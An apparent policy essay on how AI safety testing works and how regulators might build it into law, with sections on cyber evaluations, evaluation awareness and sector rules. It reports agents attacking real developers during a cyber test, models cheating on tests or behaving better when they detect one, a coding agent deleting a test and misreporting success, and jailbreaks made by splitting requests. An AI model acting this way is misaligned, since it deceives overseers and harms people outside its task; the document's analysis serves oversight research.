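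Automated cyber tests also need containment. In 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while the AI Security Institute was comparing two practice networks, using seven models in 122 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that one developer outside the institute received malicious code and rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm, but it is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. A law that requires such tests should presumably also require testers to contain them.

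### A quick screen, then experts

Anthropic's 2024 proposal would combine the two methods. A quick automated screen would check for many kinds of danger, and experts would examine in depth only the models it flagged. Anthropic wanted the screen to err towards false alarms rather than miss a dangerous model.

To take an invented example, suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that the screen catches 98% of the dangerous models and clears 70% of the safe ones. On average, it sends 4.9 dangerous models and 28.5 safe ones to the experts, about 33 in all. If the experts catch 90% of the dangerous models they see and clear 95% of the safe ones, they will find an average of 4.4 of the 5 dangerous models and wrongly flag 1.4 safe ones.

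| Invented example: 100 models, 5 of them dangerous | Models the experts examine | Dangerous models found | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 0 | 4.9 | 28.5 |
| Experts alone | 100 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Screen, then experts | 33 | 4.4 | 1.4 |

The combination finds almost as many dangerous models as the experts would alone, with a third of the expert work, but it depends on a sensitive screen. If the screen caught only 80% of the dangerous models, the two stages together would find 3.6 of the 5, and the experts could not find the one the screen missed, however skilled they were. The figure of 1.4 false alarms is probably too low. It is based on the experts being as accurate with the models the screen flags as with any others, but a safe model that gets flagged is likely to be a difficult case.

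Nobody knows the real percentages. The AI Security Institute has tried a similar system with three tiers, and it says that how reliably the lower tiers predict the results of the higher ones is an open scientific question. The first tier is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If a model seems much more capable than its predecessors, testers spend another one to two weeks on it and do some of the work by hand. The last tier, for large jumps in capability or worrying findings, takes several weeks and can include a study with human participants. OpenAI also starts with automated tests. It uses a low score to help rule out a dangerous capability, but treats a high score only as a reason to look for more evidence.

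The European code instead lets a developer skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. This avoids full examinations of minor models, but a mistake in the first assessment would carry over to every later assessment that relied on it.

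### Testing with safeguards on and off

The capability test shows how much damage the safeguards have to prevent. Testers check whether the safeguards work by trying to get past them in the public version, for example by splitting a request for a network attack into innocent-looking parts.

A test with safeguards on is closer to what users will experience, and it would be unfair to judge a well-protected product only by what it could do without protection. But the result can suddenly become invalid if someone publishes a new way around the safeguards. If a model has been stolen or anyone can download it, the result with safeguards off should get most of the weight. The same applies when a developer supplies an unprotected version to selected customers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its publicly available counterpart, so testing only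 Fable 5 would miss a version already in use.

No developer could meet a requirement for unbreakable safeguards. The UK institute found that the safeguards of every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, although protection was improving and varied between companies (DIGIT). It therefore measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. A regulator could set a minimum time or cost in the same way. It would need to revise the figure regularly, because in February 2026 the institute published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

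### Judging the remaining risk

Someone must then judge from the test results what the model could do outside the laboratory. Mythos Preview's three successes on The Last Ones show why this is difficult. The practice network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once inside the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On OpenAI's scale, this result alone would not show that the model could automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

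The European Commission asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may use words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a cost in euros. Numbers are easier to compare, but estimating the probability of a real attack from ten runs on a practice network takes a lot of guesswork. Developers must then add a safety margin in case testers missed some of the model's ability, the ability grows, or somebody defeats the safeguards. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence.

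A law could instead attach a fixed consequence to a score, so that any model that completed a certain practice attack would need stronger safeguards. Developers would know in advance what each result would require, and would find it harder to explain away a bad one. However, the institute expects undefended practice networks to become too easy to distinguish between the best models, and a rule based on one would then apply to nearly all of those models. OpenAI prefers a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which adapts better but is hard for outsiders to predict or check. As a compromise, a law could treat any model above the fixed score as dangerous unless the developer produced evidence that it was not.

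### What the report must contain

A regulator that receives only a score has to take nearly everything else on trust. The European code's requirements for a model report, together with the institute's practice, suggest that a usable report would contain at least:

- the exact version of the model that the testers used, and how it differs from the one on sale;
- the paths to harm they considered and the thresholds they set beforehand;
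- their qualifications, and the access, time and computing power they had;
- how they drew out the model's abilities, with the score at each budget;
- all relevant results, including comparisons with people and other models;
- how the safeguards performed under attack, and their known limits;
- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would change its mind;
- the reports of any outside testers, in the testers' own words.

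The regulator also needs some of the raw material from the tests. The code requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. If the samples weren't random, a developer could pick its most reassuring examples. For agents, the most useful material is the transcript, a log of what the model did at each step. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a success rate alone does not show whether a little more engineering would have let the model solve more tasks. Transcripts can also reveal cheating, which the AI Security Institute found in all of its cyber capability tests (*Updates on AISI's work*). A model that finds the hidden text through a mistake in the test setup gets the same score as one that breaks into the system.

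Publishing all this would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, with a shorter version for everyone else. Both would follow a standard structure and state how confident the auditors are in their conclusions. Under the code, the developer should send the full report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The office can accept it up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. A regulator with power to approve or block releases would need the evidence earlier.

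### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular tools, at a particular time. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute received a newer version, which it reported completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference, but the newer version also completed a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. A law that required new tests only for models with new names would not have required testing this version.

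Changes by the developer are the easiest triggers to write into law. They include further training, new tools such as web access, access to more computing power, weaker safeguards and release to a wider group. If a change undermines the developer's earlier reasons for calling the model safe, the European code requires the developer to finish a new assessment before the change goes on the market. California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Which changes trigger that requirement depends largely on the meaning of "substantially", which a regulator could clarify with examples.

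Other triggers are outside the developer's control. Somebody may discover a new way past the safeguards or publish software that makes the model better at hacking. A serious incident or near miss may reveal a gap in the original test. Tokens may also get cheaper, so that more people can afford an attack that needs 100 million of them. Under the code, developers should update their reports within a reasonable time after learning of such developments. Brundage and colleagues would go further by having findings lapse automatically once an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

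Repeating the full test after every small update would be wasteful, but a quick automated check could show whether a longer test is needed. Testing at fixed intervals would catch gradual changes that no single trigger picks up. For a developer's most capable models, the code sets the interval at six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools "have not changed", a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the current model counts as similarly safe. OpenAI's framework has a looser version of the first exception, under which the company will skip the update if it judges that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed".

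## How much can today's tests prove?

Safety tests can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they can only provide evidence that it is safe. A model that takes over a practice network even once has the ability to do so, however often it fails in other attempts. To prove that a model is safe, testers would have to rule out harm from every request, tool and setting it might encounter, and they can only try a sample.

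A success still needs checking, because the test task may be easier than the real one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its short research updates, *Notes*, that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents had used to pass a popular programming benchmark. Such an error overstates what a model can do, and experts can usually find it by looking closely at the work.

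Failures are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or stopped too early. The best evidence that a model can't do a dangerous task is that it fails at much easier ones. For example, a model that can't find the machines on a network won't be able to take over the network. Frontier models pass more of these easier tasks every year, so the case that they are safe increasingly depends on how often their safeguards fail and how often they misbehave.

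### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers send a model *n* harmful requests and its safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually use a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

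| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the result still allows | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 10 |

A model with 300 clean trials may be much safer than the table suggests, but the trials alone cannot distinguish it from one that fails once in every 100 requests. A popular chatbot can receive ten million requests in a day, and at that rate it would fail 100,000 times.

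The calculation also overstates what most real tests prove, because their trials are rarely independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same task therefore adds less information than trying a new one. If safeguards behave similarly, 300 trials made up of ten requests repeated 30 times could prove little more than ten independent trials would, and ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

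Deliberate attacks make failures more likely. If safeguards fail 1% of the time, even someone choosing requests at random would have a 95% chance of getting past them at least once in 300 attempts. Real attackers choose the requests most likely to work, learn from refusals and share what they find.

Testers have only proxy tasks for the most serious harms. More trials make the proxy score more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how well the proxy predicts the harm.

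Ordinary product failures are easier to measure. If a triage tool caught all of 300 independent heart attack cases from a hospital's own patients, that would be reasonable evidence that it misses no more than 1% of heart attacks there. If it missed any, the hospital would need more cases. Much higher reliability is hard to demonstrate, even for harmless tasks. METR reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, but gives no figure for 99%, because that would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

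### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objections

These figures are also valid only if the test measures what it is supposed to. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute gave three reasons to doubt this. Developers can game the tests, either by training a model on the questions or by choosing the tests that suit it. Small changes to a product can affect the model's behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. Finally, safety depends on who uses a product and in what setting, which a laboratory test of the model leaves out.

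The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (July 2024) drew on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. The more basic problem it identified is that testers of general-purpose models lack the strong theories that justify generalising from a test in aerospace and medicine. An engineer who has tested a wing under several loads can calculate how it will behave under others, but a tester who has tried 300 prompts has no comparable way to predict how the model will answer the next one.

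Despite these problems, the study recommended tests designed around the needs of particular regulators, and it predicted that effort and investment would overcome many of the problems. Research from 2025 and 2026 has since shown more clearly how large some of them are. It has also found two problems that the three objections don't cover: some models can detect when they are being tested, and some tests have become too easy.

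### Weak elicitation and leaked questions

The AI Security Institute's experiments with larger computing budgets showed that weak elicitation can hide much of what a model can do, so a model's failure on a test reflects the testers' methods and budget as well as the model. Using the same method for every model does not solve the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell tests from real use by adding questions to records of past conversations. Questions that worked very well with one model could do little better than chance with another, so the researchers chose the best combination for each model from a list of 20. A regulator that required identical prompts for all developers might favour the companies whose models responded worst to them.

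Leaked test questions, which researchers call contamination, can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares training a model on test questions to seeing the exam paper before the exam. In a test of dangerous knowledge, memorised answers would exaggerate the danger. In a test of safeguards, a developer could train the model to refuse the testers' exact requests while it still answered slightly different ones, which would make it look safer than it is. *Under the radar* relies on expert opinion and earlier literature for its evidence of contamination, so it supports taking precautions more than it supports any estimate of how often contamination affects safety tests.

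Testers usually keep parts of their tests secret as a precaution. The UK institute keeps some details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. METR runs its private tasks on open models only through computing providers that keep no data. But outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes, and a developer would find it hard to contest a result based on questions it had never seen. If a legal penalty depended on the result, an independent reviewer would probably need access to the questions.

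### Models that recognise a test

Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may behave worse because it infers that nothing real is at stake.

Li and colleagues collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They mainly scored each model on how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. METR found in November 2026 that recent models were also getting better at telling tests of alignment, which examine how a model tends to behave, from tests of capability. The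 models often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task looked like a trap.

Recognizing a test matters mainly if it changes how a model behaves, and the evidence that it does is newer and weaker. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined signals inside the model during simulated tasks, and in 43% of the transcripts these signals indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the results for it.

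A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, measured the effect in one environment and calls the findings tentative. If they hold more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating by a factor of almost five.

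Testers can look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in a model's written reasoning, but the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without written reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, although their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it. Frequent remarks can make a test useless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Such a test would satisfy a law that required only that testing take place, but officials would learn nothing reliable about the model's behaviour.

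The problem is worst for propensity tests. It affects capability tests mainly if the model deliberately underperforms. Recognition is also difficult to measure. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in their scores came from which model had produced the real-use records, which should not have mattered. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. A required test report should probably include that information.

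### Versions that nobody tested

The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another. This can happen unintentionally, because developers keep training a model while outsiders test it. For example, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Testers who started early would have studied a model that behaved differently from the finished one. Customers can also train a released model further on their own data, which may override its safety features.

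Testing only the released version of a model, even perfectly, would miss two kinds of risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company's staff may use a model internally long before its release, and that some of the most severe risks may arise then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

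### Tests that run out of difficulty

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model is expected to complete half the time. The measure works only if the tasks include some that the best models usually fail. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and models could soon complete tasks of that length. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

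METR then added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the best models would be able to manage tasks four times as long in only about seven months. Long tasks are also slow to prepare, since timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days.

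Some of the new tasks have no answer that a computer can check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks that depend on judgement can therefore still reveal what models cannot do. But people have to mark them, which is slow, and a developer could dispute the marking more easily than whether a program runs.

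A model that passes a test, even an easy one, has proved that it can do the task. But when a model passes nearly every test that testers can devise, they can no longer use its failures as evidence that it is too weak to be dangerous, and they may not be able to tell how far its abilities extend.

### Four ways to strengthen the evidence

One response is to give outside evaluators deeper access. Apollo Research argues that they need to examine a model's internal workings, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless. Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 show that internal signals can reveal recognition that the model does not mention. Evaluators also benefit from seeing a model's written reasoning and learning what its developer knows. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning that exposed many cases of cheating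 and helped the evaluators judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, although METR then had to rely partly on the company's word. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the most access, equal to that of employees. It has an interest in the idea, because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator itself.

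More access and more testing also make containment more important for preventing incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated that break-in on site at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Testing during training would let evaluators examine a model several times before it was finished. They might see a bad tendency emerge before the model could conceal it. Apollo Research accepts that the case for this testing depends on whether hidden goals are substantially easier to detect during training than afterwards, which is still an open question. If nobody can detect them at any stage, the extra tests will not help with that problem, though they would still catch dangers that arise before release.

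Monitoring after release covers far more cases than laboratory tests do, and it records real behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a software test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. A trial of 100 independent sessions would have a 13% chance of missing a problem of that frequency. Monitoring suits frequent, reversible failures like this one, but it is a poor safeguard against a single catastrophe. Developers also cannot monitor copies of a model that other people run on their own computers.

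The fourth response is to require a written argument for safety, often called a safety case. The developer lists the claims that safety depends on, the evidence for each, and the gaps that remain. METR's researchers did this on a small scale for a monitor that blocks individual actions by AI agents during tests. A safety case can combine test results with monitoring, security measures and facts about who will have access to the model, so the conclusion does not depend on a single score.

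Combining evidence helps most when the pieces have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three checks has a 10% chance of missing a certain danger. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if all three fail whenever the model recognises a test, the chance that they all miss it could be close to 10%.

Outsiders therefore need to examine the argument as well as the tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A legal requirement could give reviewers access to the underlying evidence and remove the company's veto.

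### Which legal uses tests can support

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked three official uses of tests from most to least workable at the time: exploring risks to inform policy, investigating a particular model or company, and licensing or compulsory testing before release. Licensing still looks the least workable, if a licence means an official finding that a frontier model is safe. Tests have improved since then, but models have also become better at recognising them, and tests become too easy for new models sooner.

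Compulsory testing is easier to justify when the law attaches consequences to bad results. Regulators have good grounds to require stronger safeguards or tighter security when a dangerous capability is verified, and to require a repair when an attack on the safeguards succeeds. Today's tests can also support duties to report results and, where a regulator can collect enough realistic cases, limits on common errors in products. They cannot show that a frontier model's risk of catastrophe is below one in a million, so if approval depended on such a figure, no developer could supply the evidence.

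The law should also be careful about what a developer gains from a pass. A pass means that testers with a certain amount of skill, access, time and computing power did not find a danger. That is useful to a regulator, but it would be weak grounds for exempting the developer from monitoring its model or from liability if the model later causes harm.

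## How would testing be built into the regulation of each sector?

Sector regulators are a natural choice for product-level tests because they already demand evidence of how well heart valves, braking systems and credit models perform. They know details of the setting that a laboratory tester would have to guess, such as how many patients one nurse looks after on a night shift. They can also weigh benefit against harm. A cancer-detection tool that misses some tumours may still save lives if doctors working alone miss more, but a test of the model alone doesn't include that comparison. In many sectors a company can't start selling without a clearance, a licence or a permit, so the regulator can add an AI test to the existing application.

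The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) noted that regulators' aims also differ a good deal. Britain's medicines regulator must ensure that products are effective as well as safe, while its Financial Conduct Authority protects customers, competition and the stability of the financial system. A wrong answer from the same model could delay a hospital patient's treatment or cost a bank customer a refund, so the two regulators would need different tests and limits.

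### What falls between the sectors

No sector regulator is responsible for the general-purpose model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines places that have no frontier developer of their own. It points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it, but nobody can see those capabilities by looking at a single application. A bank examiner reviewing a complaints assistant has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen, and wouldn't know how to find out.

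About four in five of the public bodies in the study had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. Their duties mostly applied to companies they already supervised, such as banks and online platforms. Outside the EU, which has separate duties for general-purpose models, none of the 20 jurisdictions required developers to evaluate their models.

Sector rules also miss some products. Medical device law generally applies to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. A general chatbot may answer thousands of questions about chest pain every day, but if no one has sold it as a medical device, the medicines regulator may never examine it. When several regulators examine products built on the same model, each may ask the model's developer for much the same evidence.

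### Medicine: clearance and planned changes

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is about as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. New kinds of low-risk or moderate-risk device go through a fuller review, and the highest-risk devices need approval, usually with evidence from clinical trials. Clearance is quick because it relies on earlier products, so it suits a tool that measures tumours on a scan better than an assistant that talks with patients, since few earlier products resemble the assistant.

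Unlike a drug, software changes after it is approved. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass, and how it has assessed the possible harms. It can then make any change that stays within the plan without a new application. For example, the maker of a scan-reading tool could plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, provided that the tool still finds at least as many tumours on a fixed set of test images. The plan has to be specific, so it would be hard to write one for replacing an entire general-purpose model with one that doesn't exist yet.

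Clearance allows a device to be sold, but often doesn't establish how much it helps. A large Swedish trial measured this for one use of AI by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by radiologists with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two would read the riskiest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) gives the full results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms.

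The benefit to patients is less certain than those figures suggest, because some tumours found by screening would never have caused harm. A fall in the number of cancers that appear between screenings would be better evidence that finding the extra cancers helps patients. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain the difference. The trial is still strong evidence that the AI can save work without making screening worse, and its interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

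The trial showed how radiologists responded to the AI's advice, which a laboratory test on stored scans could not have done. But it began recruiting in 2021 and did not report its full results until 2026. Developers replace general-purpose models much faster than that, so if a regulator required such a trial for every version, the results would usually arrive when the version was no longer in use.

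### Finance: checking banks' models

Banks were checking statistical models long before chatbots existed. A bank may use one model to estimate which borrowers will default and another to spot money laundering, and a mistake in either can be expensive. Under US supervisory guidance from 2011, banks had to check whether the theory behind a model made sense and whether its predictions came true. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of loans will default and 5% do, the bank needs to find out why. This checking, called validation, continues for as long as the bank uses the model.

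In April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced that guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It keeps validation and monitoring and extends them to products a bank buys from others. But it leaves out generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, a definition that suits credit scoring much better than writing letters to customers. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it.

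The industry welcomed the change. The president of the American Bankers Association told the ABA Banking Journal (2026) that the old guidance predated generative AI and had created a great deal of uncertainty. But taking generative AI out of the guidance doesn't obviously reduce that uncertainty, since a bank still has to decide how to check a complaints assistant and now has less official advice.

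In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in their ordinary business. "Super intelligence" is the agency's expanded term for artificial intelligence, as EconoTimes' *OCC Issues Framework on Banks' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

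Bank examination differs from device clearance in its timing, since a bank can usually start using a system before answering the examiner's questions. That is tolerable for mistakes the bank can correct, such as a wrongly refused refund, but less suitable for agents that move money. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to act on the danger just as federal agencies were leaving agents out of their guidance.

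Checking each bank separately also misses the harm that comes from many banks making the same mistake at once. If twenty banks use the same general-purpose model to judge market news, all twenty could misjudge it in the same way on the same morning. Each bank's own validation might still look satisfactory, so a financial regulator would need to test the banks together.

### Road vehicles: permits, recalls and crash data

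American car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the federal regulator does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The regulator relies on crash reports and on recalls, in which the manufacturer must correct a defect in vehicles already on the road. States decide who may operate a driverless car. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a human driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. Separate permits let the department restrict one use of a car without banning the others.

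The department used that power against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, in November 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways under both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

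Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported. The DMV's decision is consistent with that figure, because a car can have a low crash rate overall and a high one in a rare situation. Suppose that a driverless car crashes ten times as often as a person on 1% of its miles, and a tenth as often on the other 99%. If human drivers crash equally often in both settings, the car's overall rate is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.2 times the human rate. The company could truthfully report 80% fewer crashes even though its cars were a serious danger in that one setting. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has published a crash rate for Waymo in construction zones, but it shows why a regulator needs results for each road type as well as a total.

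Waymo also had an earlier chance to fix the problem. According to the DMV's spokesman in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents on 18 May. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into highway construction zones, TechCrunch reported. A recurrence after a recall is good evidence that the repair did not work, even if nobody was hurt.

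The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had previously used freeways in five of its operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars still carried passengers on city streets.

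A regulator would find it harder to be this precise about chatbots. Subjects are less clearly defined than roads, and a developer can't reliably keep a general-purpose model away from one subject the way a company can keep a car off certain roads.

### The EU: testing through product law

The high-risk systems that need a conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act fall into two groups. The first covers listed uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The second covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where existing product law requires an outside assessment. Most AI medical devices belong to the second group, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Their makers must show that they have managed the risks, used suitable data, provided for human oversight, and made the system accurate, robust and secure. They must also monitor the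 system after it goes on sale.

These duties were due to begin in 2026 and 2027. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk AI | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

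For systems intended for public authorities, the law firm Cooley gives a later date of 2 August 2030.

Makers of AI systems carry out some conformity assessments themselves. Among the listed uses, the regulation provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. The maker of a credit-scoring system, for example, checks its own work against the requirements. Some product laws also allow manufacturers to follow an official standard instead of going to an outside assessor. All but minor medical devices do go to an outside assessor. These assessors, called notified bodies, are usually private companies that a government has authorised.

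Using existing product law avoids duplication. A device maker can go through a single procedure that covers both sets of rules, as Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical notified bodies, has stressed. A triage tool is both a listed high-risk use and a medical device, and under the amended law it goes through the device procedure. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it can relax because product law already provides equal protection.

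The industry group MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical devices had not. Machinery has moved to a second list, where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the sector's own law has to adopt equivalent ones. Civil aviation is treated the same way. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws, and Taylor Wessing expects device law to become the main framework if it passes. The European Parliament had aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the vote would take place in December.

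Moving devices to the second list would give their makers one set of rules and one regulator, but the AI requirements could enter the sector's law late or in a weaker form. To guard against this for machinery, the regulation obliges the Commission to write equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

Existing medical notified bodies may assess AI devices, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the duties for medical devices begin in August. The bodies can apply for a new authorisation at any time, with a single application, but Team-NB warned that they might still need a new designation and that a one-year postponement was short. If too few bodies are authorised by August 2028, safe products will be delayed along with dangerous ones.

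A company that sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. This rewards companies for launching early and for leaving a product unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

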